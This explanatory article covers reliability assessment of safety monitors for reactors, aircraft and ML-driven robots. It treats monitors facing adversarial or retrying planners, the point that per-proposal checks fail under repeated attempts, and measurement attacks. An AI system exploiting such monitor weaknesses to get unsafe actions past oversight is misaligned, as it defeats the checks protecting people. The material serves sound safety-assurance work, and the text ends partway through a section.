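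*Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) describes the two protection systems of the Sizewell B plant, either of which can shut the reactor down. The primary system runs on software. It also tests its own hardware and manages its spare components, which brought the program to about 100,000 lines. Nobody thought it plausible that so much code was free of faults, so the requirement was a failure probability of at most 0.001 per demand, where a demand is an occasion on which the reactor must shut down. The secondary system is hard-wired, does far less and needs no software.

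Both systems act only when something goes wrong in the reactor, and neither runs it the way a planner runs a robot. This makes the mathematics easier, and Littlewood and Rushby work out this case before they turn to monitors. One of the two researchers helped assess the Sizewell system in the early 1990s.

### Why two failure probabilities cannot be multiplied

Suppose the secondary system also failed on one demand in 1,000. Only if the two systems' failures were independent could engineers multiply the figures and conclude that both fail together on one demand in a million. Experiments in which several teams wrote programs for the same task showed that engineers cannot assume independence, even when the teams work separately.

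The usual explanation is that some demands are harder than others. Suppose 1% of demands are hard, and each system independently fails on a tenth of the hard ones and never on the rest. Each then fails on one demand in 1,000. Both fail on a hard demand with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, and on any demand with probability 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. This is a tenth of the failure rate of either system alone, but 100 times the 0.000001 obtained by multiplying their overall failure rates.

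In general, for two channels A and B,

P(both fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails) + Cov(θ_A, θ_B),

where θ_A and θ_B are the probabilities that A and B fail on a particular demand, and the covariance measures how far they rise and fall together. In the example it is 0.000099, which is nearly the whole answer. Assessors of real systems rarely know the covariance and cannot easily estimate it.

### A bound that uses perfection

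Littlewood and Rushby avoid the covariance by asking whether the simple channel is perfect, meaning that it will never violate the critical property, however long it operates. For Sizewell B, the property would be that the channel shuts the reactor down whenever necessary. Being perfect is different from meeting a detailed specification, since the specification may be wrong.

Let p_A be the probability that the complex channel A fails on a randomly chosen demand, and p_B the probability that the simple channel B is imperfect. (B is a single finished product, so p_B needs some interpretation. One can imagine all the versions of B that comparable teams might have built with the same methods, and take p_B as the fraction with at least one relevant fault.) The derivation is short:

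1. On any demand, A either fails or succeeds, and B is either perfect or imperfect. This gives four combinations.
2. If A succeeds, the reactor shuts down. If A fails and B is perfect, B shuts it down. The system can therefore fail only when A fails and B is imperfect.
3. An imperfect B might still handle this particular demand, but Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst, which is that an imperfect B fails whenever A does. Hence P(system fails) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect).
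4. By the definition of conditional probability, the right-hand side equals P(A fails, given that B is imperfect) × P(B is imperfect).
5. B's imperfection is a fact about its design and is the same on every demand, so it reveals nothing about whether A will fail on this one. The first factor is therefore just p_A, and P(system fails) ≤ p_A × p_B.

With p_A = 0.001 and p_B = 0.01, the bound is 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001, or one failure in 100,000 demands.

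Step 5 would not work if it were about B failing rather than B being imperfect. If B fails on a demand, the demand is probably a hard one, so A is more likely to fail too. The new argument allows for hard demands in step 3, by assuming that an imperfect B fails whenever A does.

A correctness proof is evidence that p_B is small, but it cannot replace perfection here. The proof shows that B meets its specification. If the specification is wrong, a proven B can still fail, and step 2 no longer holds.

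Rushby, in *On the reliability of Monitored Systems*, calls the bound a theorem. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in the later *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system* (2017), call the independence in step 5 an assumption, though one they consider realistic. Their wording seems safer, because if two teams work from the same wrong account of how the coolant behaves, that one mistake can both make A fail and make B imperfect.

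### Uncertainty about the two numbers

So far p_A and p_B have been known quantities, but an assessor of a protection system has to judge what they are. That leaves two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatory uncertainty is chance in the world, which is why even someone who knows that a coin is fair cannot predict the next toss. Epistemic uncertainty is lack of knowledge, such as not knowing whether the coin is fair, and more tosses can reduce it.

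An assessor's beliefs about p_A and p_B can still be dependent. Littlewood and Rushby give the example of assessors who see A fail in testing, begin to wonder whether the developers understood the requirements, and so lower their opinion of B too. As a hypothetical example, suppose an assessor thinks it equally likely that the project went well, with p_A = 0.0002 and p_B = 0.002, or badly, with p_A = 0.0018 and p_B = 0.018. The averages are 0.001 and 0.01, as before, but the average of p_A × p_B is 0.0000164, which is 64% higher than the product of the averages.

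Few people can state how their beliefs about two such quantities hang together. Littlewood and Rushby therefore collect everything that could affect both channels, such as misunderstood requirements or shared parts, into one probability C. If a common fault exists, they treat A as certain to fail and B as certain to be imperfect. The bound becomes

P(system fails) ≤ C + (1 − C) × P_A × P_B,

where P_A and P_B are the assessor's average estimates, leaving common faults aside. Since C is small, C + P_A × P_B is close enough.

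They suggest 0.00001 for C, following the British nuclear practice of accepting no lower figure for common-cause failures. With P_A = 0.001 and P_B = 0.01, the total is 0.00002, twice the earlier answer. Rushby uses a more optimistic P_B of 0.001 and gets 0.000011. Reducing P_B tenfold therefore cuts the total by less than half, and even if the simple channel were certain to be perfect, the total would still be 0.00001. Further work on B is worth little unless the assessors can also justify a smaller C.

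The evidence for the three numbers is uneven. Random testing that imitates real operation can support values of P_A down to about 0.0001. A single failure of B in its final testing would disprove the claim that B is perfect, and the engineers would have to replace the channel. If B passes, the value of P_B depends on proofs, reviews and the assessors' opinion of both. Littlewood and Rushby admit that, when they wrote, nobody had experience of assessing such probabilities.

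An alternative rule is to "multiply the claims and add the doubts". Someone who is 95% confident that p_A is below 0.0001 and 90% confident that p_B is below 0.0001 can be at least 85% confident that the system fails on fewer than one demand in 100 million. The remaining 15% can matter a great deal, though. In one example from Zhao and colleagues, an assessor is 95% confident that p_A is below 0.00001 and 95% confident that p_B is below 0.01. The assessor can conclude only that the average failure probability is at most about 0.05, because both channels might be useless in the remaining 5% of cases. If the assessor is also certain that p_A is at most 0.001 and p_B at most 0.1, this bound drops to about 0.000005.

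### Almost perfect channels

Testing cannot distinguish a perfect channel from one that fails once in a billion demands. In their earlier work, Zhao and colleagues had found that, on the most pessimistic reading of an assessor's initial beliefs, even an endless run of successful tests need not raise confidence in perfection. They therefore relax the claim. A channel is quasi-perfect if its probability of failure on demand is at most some very small number ε. If p_B now stands for the probability that B is not quasi-perfect, the bound is

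P(system fails) ≤ ε(1 − p_B) + p_A × p_B.

Setting ε to zero gives the original bound.

Zhao and colleagues suggest choosing ε so that a quasi-perfect channel will probably not fail in its lifetime. A reactor with two demands a year has 100 in fifty years, and ε = 0.0001 gives a 99% chance of no failure in any of them. But with the p_A and p_B used above, this ε raises the bound to about 0.00011, eleven times the original. Keeping the bound close to the original requires a much smaller ε, and so a much longer test.

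Their illustrative calculations start from an experiment in which 27 teams wrote programs to solve the same problem and six of the programs never failed in testing. They set ε at one in a million. The worst-case probability that B is not quasi-perfect is still 0.74 after 100,000 successful tests, and falls to 0.00014 after ten million. The first figure is unsurprising, since a program that fails slightly more often than once in a million demands will usually pass 100,000 tests.

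### Monitors, false alarms and missed alarms

Either protection channel can shut the reactor down on its own, so adding a second one makes missed shutdowns rarer and unnecessary shutdowns more common. This tradeoff is sharper when one channel operates the system and the other only monitors it, as with an AI planner and its safety monitor.

Littlewood and Rushby treat this as a separate architecture. The working channel operates all the time, so it has no demands, only a rate F_A at which it violates a safety requirement. The monitor can raise an alarm that takes the working channel out of service, and some larger system then has to cope with the loss. Let P₁ be the probability that the monitor has a fault that could make it miss a violation, and P₂ the probability that it has a fault that could make it raise a false alarm. Then

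omission rate ≤ M₁ + F_A × P₁

commission rate ≤ M₂ + F₂ × P₂,

where F₂ is the rate of false alarms from a monitor that has the second kind of fault. M₁ and M₂ are the rates of missed and false alarms due to parts that the two channels share, such as sensors. Multiplying each rate by the cost of one such failure and adding the results gives the risk per hour.

Suppose a robot's planner creates a dangerous situation once every 1,000 hours, and the shared parts fail dangerously once every million hours. If P₁ = 0.001, the omission rate is at most two per million hours. If the planner creates dangerous situations ten times as often, the limit rises to eleven per million hours.

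P₁ is the probability that the monitor has a relevant fault, not the share of accidents that it fails to prevent. A value of 0.001 means that the monitor is 99.9% likely to have no relevant fault. If it does have one, every robot that runs the same software has it too, and the monitor may miss many accidents across the fleet.

The planner's failure rate does not appear in the commission formula, because only the monitor can raise a false alarm. Littlewood and Rushby conclude that P₂ may have to be as low as one in a million where a false alarm has serious consequences. They think a P₂ of about one in 1,000 could be enough if testing shows that even a faulty monitor would seldom raise false alarms. P₂ can be higher than this for a delivery robot, which only delays its operator a little when it stops needlessly on a pavement, but it must be lower for a car that could brake hard on a motorway.

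These formulas cover faults in the monitor, but not a poor choice of what to monitor. The monitor that blanked the Airbus A300's displays in 1997 was working as designed, but its limit on roll rate was badly chosen. The Airbus A340 that lost two engines for lack of fuel in 2005 had an independent computer that checked the fuel levels, but the aircraft's warning computer ignored alarms from it unless both main fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby suspect that this was meant to avoid false alarms. They would rather have monitored how the fuel was distributed among the tanks, which could have given a warning much earlier in the flight.

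### A protection that injured passengers: Learmonth, 2008

On 7 October 2008, an Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet between Singapore and Perth when its nose dropped. Almost everyone who was not strapped in hit the ceiling. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured, including 12 people who were seriously hurt, and the pilots diverted to Learmonth in Western Australia. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *In-flight upset* (2011) traced the dive to the flight control computers, where two protective functions had responded to a false angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air). A wing stalls when this angle is too large.

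Three sensor units supplied this angle. The computers normally used the average of units 1 and 2, and they compared all three to catch errors. If unit 1 or 2 differed too much from the middle value, the computers used the last good figure for 1.2 seconds and then accepted the next readings as valid. That day, unit 1 produced brief false spikes. One spike started the 1.2-second wait, and another was present when the wait ended. The computers averaged a false 50.6 degrees with a true angle of about 2.3 and acted on the result, 26 degrees. One protection moved the elevators, the control surfaces on the tail, by 4 degrees, and the other protection moved them by 6. The pilots' controls had no effect on the dive for nearly two seconds.

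In a footnote, Littlewood and Rushby blame the software that rejects spikes and write that it had no diverse backup. According to ATSB's fuller account, each computer had a command channel and a monitoring channel. Different teams wrote the software for the two channels, but from the same specification. The monitoring channel did detect a disagreement, but only because the two channels sampled the sensor data at slightly different moments, and by then the nose was already going down. Another computer of the same type took over the elevators. Less than three minutes later, it commanded a second, milder dive.

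The fault was in the specification, so flawless code would not have prevented the accident. In the monitoring formulas, the fault belongs in M₂, with the sensor processing that every channel shared. Airbus had introduced it in the early 1990s while correcting a different problem found in flight tests, and the company's safety analysis missed the pattern of two spikes 1.2 seconds apart.

According to the ATSB, the accident was the only known case in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and A340. That rate, less than four per hundred million hours, is within what the certification rules allow for an event of this severity. By that standard the algorithm was close to quasi-perfect, although it had contained the fault since the aircraft entered service in 1992. Airbus has since redesigned it.

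### What counts as a demand when a robot drives

The figure of one failure in 100,000 demands means little without a definition of "demand". The delivery robot's monitor checks ten times a second, or 36,000 times an hour. If each check counted as a demand, one failure in 100,000 would allow a failure about every three hours.

Zhao and colleagues reject this way of counting even for reactors. They count each demand as a whole episode, from the moment the plant leaves safe operation until it has shut down. Months of normal running separate these episodes, so treating them as independent is reasonable. For the robot, the equivalent is an encounter in which the planner's commands would break the safety rule unless the monitor intervened. On a crowded pavement such encounters can overlap, and low sun may affect all of them for an hour. A thousand encounters on one bright afternoon are therefore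 much weaker evidence than a thousand independent ones.

The monitoring formulas use a rate per hour for the planner, so they don't rely on demands. The difficulty with demands returns when an engineer tries to show by testing that a monitor is quasi-perfect. Suppose each of 200 robots has ten such encounters a day for five years, or 3.65 million in all. For a 99% chance that the monitor never fails in any of them, ε must be no more than about three in a billion, compared with one in 10,000 for the reactor. Showing this by testing would take hundreds of millions of independent encounters.

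### Whether a monitor with cameras can be possibly perfect

The delivery robot's monitor compares the distance to the nearest person with 3.6 metres. This takes a few lines of code, which an assessor could reasonably call possibly perfect. But the distance comes from cameras or LiDAR, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. How well a monitored quantity matches the real event varies from one demand to the next, so Littlewood and Rushby say engineers should measure that match as reliability and not claim it as perfection.

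This largely removes the advantage of their method. If the assessor counts the sensing as part of the monitor, and everyone agrees that the sensing will sometimes miss a person, the monitor is certainly imperfect. P₁ is therefore 1, and the bound on the omission rate is no lower than the planner's failure rate. The monitor may still prevent most accidents, but the assessor cannot use this bound to show that.

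An assessor could instead treat possible faults in the monitor's code separately from the limits of its sensors. Let q be the probability that the monitor's sensors miss the person in a situation where the planner is about to cause harm. The omission rate is then at most M₁ + F_A × (P₁ + q). If P₁ is 0.001 and q is 0.05, sensing adds fifty times as much to this bound as possible faults in the code. The engineers would have to measure q in the situations where the planner fails, which amounts to measuring coverage. An average over ordinary days could be far too optimistic, because a child in dark clothes at dusk is hard for the planner's cameras to detect and probably for the monitor's as well. The assessor therefore has to account for the covariance between planner and monitor failures, which the argument from perfection was meant to avoid.

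Different sensors can reduce it. Nuclear engineers have long built protection channels that measure physically different quantities, such as temperature, pressure and flow. Similarly, a robot's planner could use cameras while its monitor used LiDAR and stopped the robot for anything solid within 3.6 metres. This monitor would not have to recognise people, so its engineers would have less to get wrong, but it would stop for lamp posts and bins. A monitor that only limited the robot's speed, using sensors on its own wheels, would be much closer to the hard-wired system at Sizewell B. It would make a collision less severe, but it could not stop the robot from driving into someone.

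## Whether the assurance survives a change of planner

Developers often retrain driving networks, and car manufacturers collect data from vehicles on the road for this purpose. If the delivery robot's operator installs a new network every month, someone has to decide each month whether the old safety argument still applies. Under the numbered argument, it seems to, because the monitor checks every command regardless of which network produced it. But the numbered argument holds only if the monitor never passes an unsafe command, and few real monitors meet that standard.

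A developer with an imperfect monitor may instead hope to estimate the accident rate by multiplying how often the planner alone would cause an accident by the fraction of those accidents that the monitor fails to prevent. For the delivery robot, that gave one injury per 10 million kilometres. With a new planner that is twice as safe on its own, the same calculation gives one per 20 million, with no new tests of the monitor. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) call this solution illusory in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*. The fraction that the monitor fails to prevent is an average over the hazards that one particular planner creates, and a new planner may create different ones.

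Suppose that over some long distance the robot's old planner would hit 80 people standing in its path and 20 people stepping out of doorways. The monitor prevents 95% of the first kind of collision and 10% of the second, which leaves 4 + 18 = 22 collisions, so coverage is 78%. The new planner is much better at avoiding people in its path but drives closer to the buildings. It would hit 10 people standing in its path and 30 stepping out of doorways. With the monitor, 0.5 + 27 = 27.5 collisions remain, and coverage is 31%. The new planner alone would cause 60% fewer collisions than the old one, but with the monitor running, the robot causes 25% more than it did before.

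If doorway collisions had stayed at 20, coverage would still have fallen, to 38%, but only 18.5 collisions would have remained. A fall in coverage is therefore harmless in itself. In this example, the robot becomes less safe only because the new planner creates more of the hazards that the monitor handles badly.

The theory predates the use of neural networks as planners. In *Assessing Asymmetric Fault-Tolerant Software*, Popov and Strigini (2010) studied software in which one part does the work and another checks it. They showed that such designs are as hard to assess as designs with several equal versions, and that the problems are somewhat subtler.

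### Five versions of one driver

Terrosi and colleagues tested whether this happens in practice. They used CARLA, an open-source simulator of city driving, and trained a neural network by reinforcement learning to turn sensor data directly into driving commands. They saved the network at five stages of training, which gave them five versions of the planner.

The monitor stayed the same throughout and used no machine learning. It had its own LiDAR, so it did not share the planner's sensors. It compared two successive scans to track the objects around the car and estimate how fast the car was approaching them. If an object ahead was too close for the car's braking distance, the monitor triggered emergency braking.

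Each test trip started at one of 150 places in the simulated city and led through 15 others. The researchers combined the trips with four levels of traffic and four sets of random events, which made 2,400 scenarios. The lightest traffic had 30 pedestrians and 15 vehicles. The other levels doubled the pedestrians, the vehicles or both.

Every version of the planner first drove every scenario without the monitor, until it crashed or arrived. The researchers then replayed the same drive with the monitor running, but they let it brake only in the last two seconds before the recorded crash. Without this restriction, an early false alarm might have slowed the car so that it never met the hazard, and the researchers would have credited the monitor with a crash it avoided by luck. They counted any alert before those two seconds as a false alarm.

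Training made the planner safer overall, though not steadily, as the third version crashed more often than the second. The second and fifth versions were the best two. This is how they compare, in crashes per kilometre:

| Traffic | Version | Crashes alone | Coverage | Crashes with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lightest | 2 | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.120 |
| | 5 | 0.29 | 0.57 | 0.125 |
| Twice the pedestrians | 2 | 0.48 | 0.73 | 0.130 |
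| | 5 | 0.32 | 0.54 | 0.147 |
| Twice the vehicles | 2 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.1725 |
| | 5 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.204 |
| Twice both | 2 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.192 |
| | 5 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.220 |

At every level of traffic, the fifth version of the planner crashed less often than the second without the monitor, but more often when both had it. The reversal was largest with twice as many vehicles. In that traffic, the fifth version crashed 26% less often than the second without the monitor and 18% more often with it. The monitor still made every version safer, and the car was safer with the fifth version than with the first.

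A developer who had measured coverage on the second version and reused it for the fifth would have underestimated the crash rate with the monitor. Averaged over the four levels, the calculation would have given 0.107 crashes per kilometre, but the measured rate was 0.174.

The fall in coverage is too large to be chance, but the rise in crashes is less certain. Each level had 600 scenarios with at most one crash in each, so at the level with twice the vehicles, the monitor missed at most 240 of the fifth version's crashes and 150 of the second's. The ratio of two rates estimated from so few crashes has a standard error of at least 10%, so an 18% increase at one level could be chance. Crashes rose at all four levels, which makes chance a less likely explanation, although the levels shared the same 150 starting points.

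Terrosi and colleagues claim only that the effect can occur. Their car was immature and crashed every 1 to 3.5 kilometres, so they do not expect the figures to apply to real vehicles, and they say the experiment does not show whether such reversals are common or rare. They also trained only one network, and another training run might have given a different result. No replication seems to have appeared since.

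The monitor in the experiment could prevent crashes but never cause one, because its brakes worked only when a crash was already coming. On a real road, hard braking for no reason can get a car hit from behind. In the two settings with more vehicles, the false alarm rate doubled from 0.004 in the first version to 0.008 in the fifth. If that rate is per simulation step, at ten steps per second, 0.008 means a false alarm about every 12 seconds on average. A planner could also learn bold manoeuvres that it would complete safely but that make the monitor brake. Including crashes caused by the monitor might therefore have made the reversal worse.

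### A guarantee that holds for every planner

Wan and colleagues reach a seemingly opposite conclusion. In a draft preprint of September 2026, they prove that a developer may retrain or replace the planner without a new safety argument if the monitor works in a particular way. The paper is purely mathematical and reports no tests on a machine.

Their monitor does not judge proposals one at a time. Before each decision, it works out a whole set of permitted actions, and the fallback takes over if the planner chooses anything outside the set. As before, a safe action is one that keeps the rule and leaves the machine in a recoverable state. The guarantee then has three requirements:

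- The set contains no unsafe action, except with a small probability that the developer can bound.
- The planner has no other route to the motors and cannot add actions to the set.
- The engineers have certified the fallback, and the model behind it, in advance.

The wall robot illustrates the first requirement. It is moving at 2 metres per second, and its sensors show only that the wall is between 1.4 and 2 metres away. At 2 metres, the robot could safely accelerate as hard as it can. At 1.4 metres, it can safely hold its speed but not accelerate, because 0.2 seconds later it would be 1 metre from the wall and would need exactly that distance to stop. The monitor must permit only what is safe at every distance consistent with the sensor readings, so the permitted set is "hold speed or brake". The planner can now propose any command, any number of times, and the monitor will still block every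 command to accelerate.

Over a period with T checks, the guarantee is

P(the machine breaks the rule) ≤ Γ + (ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε_T) + η.

Γ is the probability that at some check the true state is outside the monitor's set of possible states. For the wall robot, this would happen if the wall were really 1.2 metres away. ε_t is the probability that at check t the monitor miscalculates and allows an action that is unsafe in one of the possible states. The last term, η, is the probability that the advance certification does not hold, for example because the floor is more slippery than the engineers allowed for.

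The proof takes four steps:

1. Suppose that none of these failures happens in the whole period.
2. At every check, the true state is then one that the monitor considers possible. Every permitted action is safe in all the possible states, so it is safe in the true one.
3. If the planner chooses a permitted action, that action is safe. If it chooses anything else, the fallback takes over from a state in which it works. Either way, the machine keeps the rule.
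4. So the machine can break the rule only if at least one of the failures happens, and the probability of that is no greater than the sum of their probabilities.

None of these steps depends on how the planner chooses. Wan and colleagues allow for a planner that has access to the true state and the set, and that plans its choices over time to do as much harm as possible. The developer can even swap planners mid-drive without changing the bound.

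They also prove that the first requirement is necessary for a guarantee that covers every planner. The worst possible planner would choose an unsafe action whenever the set contained one. With this planner, the probability that an unsafe action reaches the motors equals the probability that the set contains one, so bounding a different error rate would not give the same guarantee. An unsafe action in this sense does not always lead to an accident, though, so a machine that misses the requirement may still be safe for other reasons.

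The sum of the ε terms can be large even when each term is tiny. A robot that works ten hours a day and checks ten times a second makes about 131 million checks a year. If each check had a one-in-a-billion chance of letting in an unsafe action, the sum would be 0.13, which is useless as a guarantee. Wan and colleagues therefore recommend a fixed calculation with no random element, such as comparing a worst-case braking distance with the smallest possible distance to the wall. Engineers can prove such a calculation correct in advance, which makes every ε zero and leaves only Γ + η.

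Most of the remaining difficulty is in Γ, and developers can easily make that difficulty look smaller than it is. If a monitor estimates 13 independent quantities with a 95% interval for each, all 13 intervals are right at once only 51% of the time. Γ also covers the whole period, and developers can infer little about a year of checks from an interval that is right 95% of the time at a single check.

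The theorem applies to one monitor on one route to the motors. Extending it to a robot with separate monitors for its wheels and its arm would require a further argument.

### A planner that tries again

Many monitors judge proposals one at a time. A monitor might score each proposed path with a neural network, or simulate it a few times with random disturbances. Its developer might show that it approves an unsafe path only 5% of the time. Wan and colleagues warn that this figure does not hold for a planner that proposes another path after a rejection.

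Suppose roadworks block the pavement and every path the planner can think of is unsafe. It proposes one, the monitor rejects it, and the planner proposes another. If the monitor's errors are independent, the probability that at least one unsafe path gets through in k tries is

1 − (1 − 0.05)^k.

This is 40% for 10 tries and 92% for 50. The planner need not be adversarial, since planners commonly produce many candidates and use the first acceptable one.

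How much the probability of passing an unsafe path increases with repeated tries depends on how the monitor's errors are related. If the errors always coincide, so that the monitor passes either all the unsafe paths or none, the probability stays at 5%. In the worst case the errors never coincide, and the probability rises by five percentage points with each try until it reaches 100% at the twentieth. A developer who doesn't know how the errors are related has to plan for the worst case. To keep the probability at 5% over 50 tries, the monitor may pass an unsafe path only once in 1,000 tests, and something has to stop the planner after the fiftieth try.

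A planner update can create this problem even if the monitor stays the same. If the old planner handed over to the fallback after one rejection and the new one makes up to 50 attempts, the chance of an unsafe path getting through at the roadworks rises from 5% to 92%. A monitor that works out the whole set in advance does not have this weakness, because it checks every proposal against the same set.

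### When safe and dangerous scenes look alike

The second warning applies to every monitor, including one that works with sets. On the pavement ahead is either a bin bag, which the robot can safely pass at full speed, or a crouching child, whom it cannot. Three numbers describe the monitor's position:

- α is the probability that it permits full speed when the object is a child.
- β is the probability that it refuses full speed when the object is a bag.
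- δ measures how well the sensor readings distinguish the two cases. It is the largest difference that any test on the readings could show between them. At 0 the readings are statistically identical, and at 1 a perfect test exists.

Wan and colleagues prove that α + β + δ ≥ 1. Here α is the probability that the monitor permits full speed with a child ahead, β is the probability that it refuses full speed with a bag ahead, and δ is the most that the probability of passing any test on the readings can differ between the two cases. The monitor's decision is such a test, so with a bag ahead it permits full speed with probability at most α + δ. It therefore refuses with probability at least 1 − α − δ.

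If the operator accepts one wrong permission per 1,000 encounters with a child, and δ is 0.1, then β is at least 1 − 0.001 − 0.1 = 0.899, so the robot has to slow down or stop for at least about 90% of bin bags. Better software cannot improve on this, because the limit applies to any monitor using those readings.

Better sensors can lower the limit on β. A thermal camera that raised δ to 0.95 would lower it to about 5%. Taking more readings may also help, but slowly. In one standard model with random sensor noise, the upper limit that Wan and colleagues derive for δ grows with the square root of the number of readings, so doubling that limit takes four times as many readings. If the two cases give identical readings, taking more of them will not help tell the cases apart.

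The robot can also be safe without knowing which object it sees. The operator can keep it to places where no children can be, or the planner can choose an action that is safe in both cases, such as passing slowly and at a distance. The fallback can also stop the robot.

*Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) derives a similar limit for mobile phone networks in which an attacker controls some of the measurements. The attacker can make a safe and an unsafe course of events produce the same readings, and any monitor that relies on those readings must then either interrupt safe operation or miss the danger. The limit is less strict if the monitor only has to determine which side of the safety boundary the system is on. Trusted measurements help most. In the example network, three counters that the attacker could not influence raised the number of corrupted channels the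 monitor could tolerate from two to six.

### How both results can be true

The experiment measured an average for particular planners, whereas the theorem gives a limit for all possible planners. A monitor that fully met the theorem's requirements would have 100% coverage with every planner, so retraining the planner could not reduce it. But the monitor in CARLA failed to prevent about a quarter of the crashes even with the planner it suited best. Such a monitor can fail to detect an obstacle or brake too late. The coverage figure combines these two failures, and how often each happens depends on where the planner takes the car.

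A limit that holds for all planners still allows the actual accident rate to change when the planner does. Suppose the theorem guarantees at most 20 violations per 100,000 robot-years. The old planner might cause only one, because it seldom enters the situations that the sensors handle badly. A new planner that causes five would make the robot five times as dangerous without breaking the guarantee. That increase matters if the operator or the regulator considers the limit itself too high.

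The harder problem is that developers usually have to estimate Γ from data collected while a particular planner was driving. Suppose the old planner kept 2 metres away from parked vans, and the monitor's sensors missed one pedestrian in 1,000. The new planner passes the vans at half a metre, so people appear from behind them much closer to the robot, and the sensors miss one in 50. The monitor's error rate is now 20 times higher, although its software is the same. In the Sizewell B bound, the share of dangerous situations that the sensors miss has risen, while the probability that the monitor has a fault is unchanged.

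Wan and colleagues deal with this by requiring that the guarantee on sensing hold for every planner. Hard physical limits on sensor error meet this requirement automatically, and some statistical methods whose validity depends only on sensor noise can meet it too. Calibrating the monitor on one planner's typical drives is not enough by itself. The theorem's assurance therefore depends partly on what can be guaranteed about the sensors. An engineer can plausibly state a largest possible error for a laser that measures the distance to a wall, but it is hard to see what such a limit would be for a camera that has to recognise a child at dusk.

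Some monitors depend on the planner by design. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, a 2026 paper, describes one that tracks a machine's movements and raises an alarm when they contradict a learned barrier function. On a robot arm, an alarm made the arm stop and lock its joints. The monitor raised no alarms in runs without faults. With the monitor switched off, the arm left its safe set in 83 of 180 runs with faults. The monitor depends on the planner and the barrier function together, and for one system the researchers retrained both at once. A developer who retrains only the planner cannot assume that the old barrier function fits the new planner.

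### What a developer needs after an update

Terrosi and colleagues conclude that a developer who relies on measured coverage has to test the planner and the monitor together after every update. They acknowledge that this is much more onerous than assessing the two separately.

For the delivery robot, measuring coverage on the road would take as much driving as testing for injuries directly. To show with 95% confidence that coverage is at least 99%, the developer needs about 300 situations in which the planner would have injured someone, and the monitor must prevent every injury. If the planner creates one such situation per 100,000 kilometres, the developer needs about 30 million kilometres of driving. The developer can reduce that distance only by reusing an old coverage figure, which the experiment showed to be risky, or by using simulation, which can produce dangerous situations quickly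 but requires the developer to show that they resemble real ones.

The old version's safety record may still be evidence that the new version is safe. Engineers have long used an older system's failure history to assess its replacement, mostly for hardware, and *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) examines the difficulties that software adds. *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini, 2022) works out how much the old version's record can add to confidence in the new one under a condition called unconditional improvement. The assessor must believe, with some probability φ, that the new version is at least as safe as the old one, however safe the old one was.

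If the old version has a very long record without failures, the assessor's confidence that the new one fails on no more than a fraction p of trips is at least

φ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [φ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − φ)(1 − p)ⁿ],

where n is the number of trips the new version has completed without failure. Here ε has a different meaning from before: it is a failure probability, lower than p, that the assessor thinks the system may well achieve. Take φ = 0.95, p = 1 in 100,000 and ε = 1 in a million. Before its first trip, the new version starts with a confidence of 95%. This rises to 97.9% after 100,000 trips without failure, and to 99.6% after 300,000. Without any credit for the old version, a conventional test would need about 300,000 trips just to reach 95%.

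The credit depends entirely on φ, and the wording of the condition matters. A weaker belief is that systems built with the new method usually turn out no worse than systems built with the old one. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues found that, under this weaker belief, more evidence of the old version's safety can eventually lower the guaranteed confidence in the new one, because the worst-case calculation gives more weight to the possibility that the old system is extraordinarily safe and the new one is not.

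Adding an independent monitor to an existing system is one example of an unconditional improvement, provided the monitor causes no accidents of its own, because the new system then fails only in situations where the old one failed too. Retraining a network gives no such assurance, because the new version may fail where the old one succeeded. The CARLA results also show that φ has to describe the whole vehicle. An assessor who correctly believed that the fifth planner drove better than the second would have been wrong to conclude that the whole vehicle did too.

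A developer who relies on the theorem of Wan and colleagues needs no new accident statistics for the safety rule, but has several things to confirm:

- The update changed nothing in the monitor's state estimation, its calculation of the set, or the fallback.
- It opened no new route to the motors, and the hardware still enforces the limits on speed and acceleration that the proof assumes.
- The bound on sensing errors covers the way the new planner drives. If the bound came from recorded drives with the old planner, the developer has to measure it again or replace it with one that holds for any planner.

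The developer should also measure how often the monitor intervenes, because the theorem does not limit how often the new planner may trigger the fallback.

With either kind of evidence, the operator can limit the damage from a mistake by installing the update on a few robots first. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, propose a method in which each period of safe operation is evidence for running a somewhat larger fleet in the next.

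Unlike changes to the planner, changes to the machine itself can make the monitor's model inaccurate. *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency* (2026) reports simulations in which researchers varied a vehicle's mass and braking force while its monitor kept the old values. The vehicle collided mainly when it was heavy or its brakes were weak. Correcting the monitor's values eliminated the collisions across the tested range, though the monitor intervened more often when the brakes were weak. A delivery robot that starts to carry heavier parcels may therefore need new values in its monitor even if its planner has not changed.

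## An aircraft that taxis with a neural network

A monitor is easiest to trust when it can measure the danger directly, without having to recognise objects. This is often possible for an aircraft taxiing along a runway, because the main danger is running off the side, and several instruments can measure the aircraft's distance from the centreline. Collins Aerospace, an avionics manufacturer, built a demonstration of such monitors with Stanford University, the Kestrel Institute and the University of Minnesota. The demonstration used a Boeing taxiing system and was part of Assured Autonomy, a programme of the US military research agency DARPA.

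### Steering by an estimate

A neural network looks at images from a camera on the aircraft and estimates two numbers. The cross-track error p is the distance from the runway centreline, and the heading error θ is the angle between the aircraft's direction and the centreline. A conventional controller steers by these estimates. *SAVER* (2024) gives the formula for one version, on a Cessna taxiing at 5 metres per second:

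φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ,

where φ is the steering angle. If the aircraft is 5 metres off the line and pointing 10 degrees away from it, the controller steers 8.1 degrees back.

The controller cannot detect a wrong estimate. If the network always places the aircraft 3 metres too far to the right, the controller steers until the estimate is zero, which leaves the aircraft taxiing 3 metres left of the centreline. By the same formula, a constant error of 5 degrees in the heading estimate has about the same effect.

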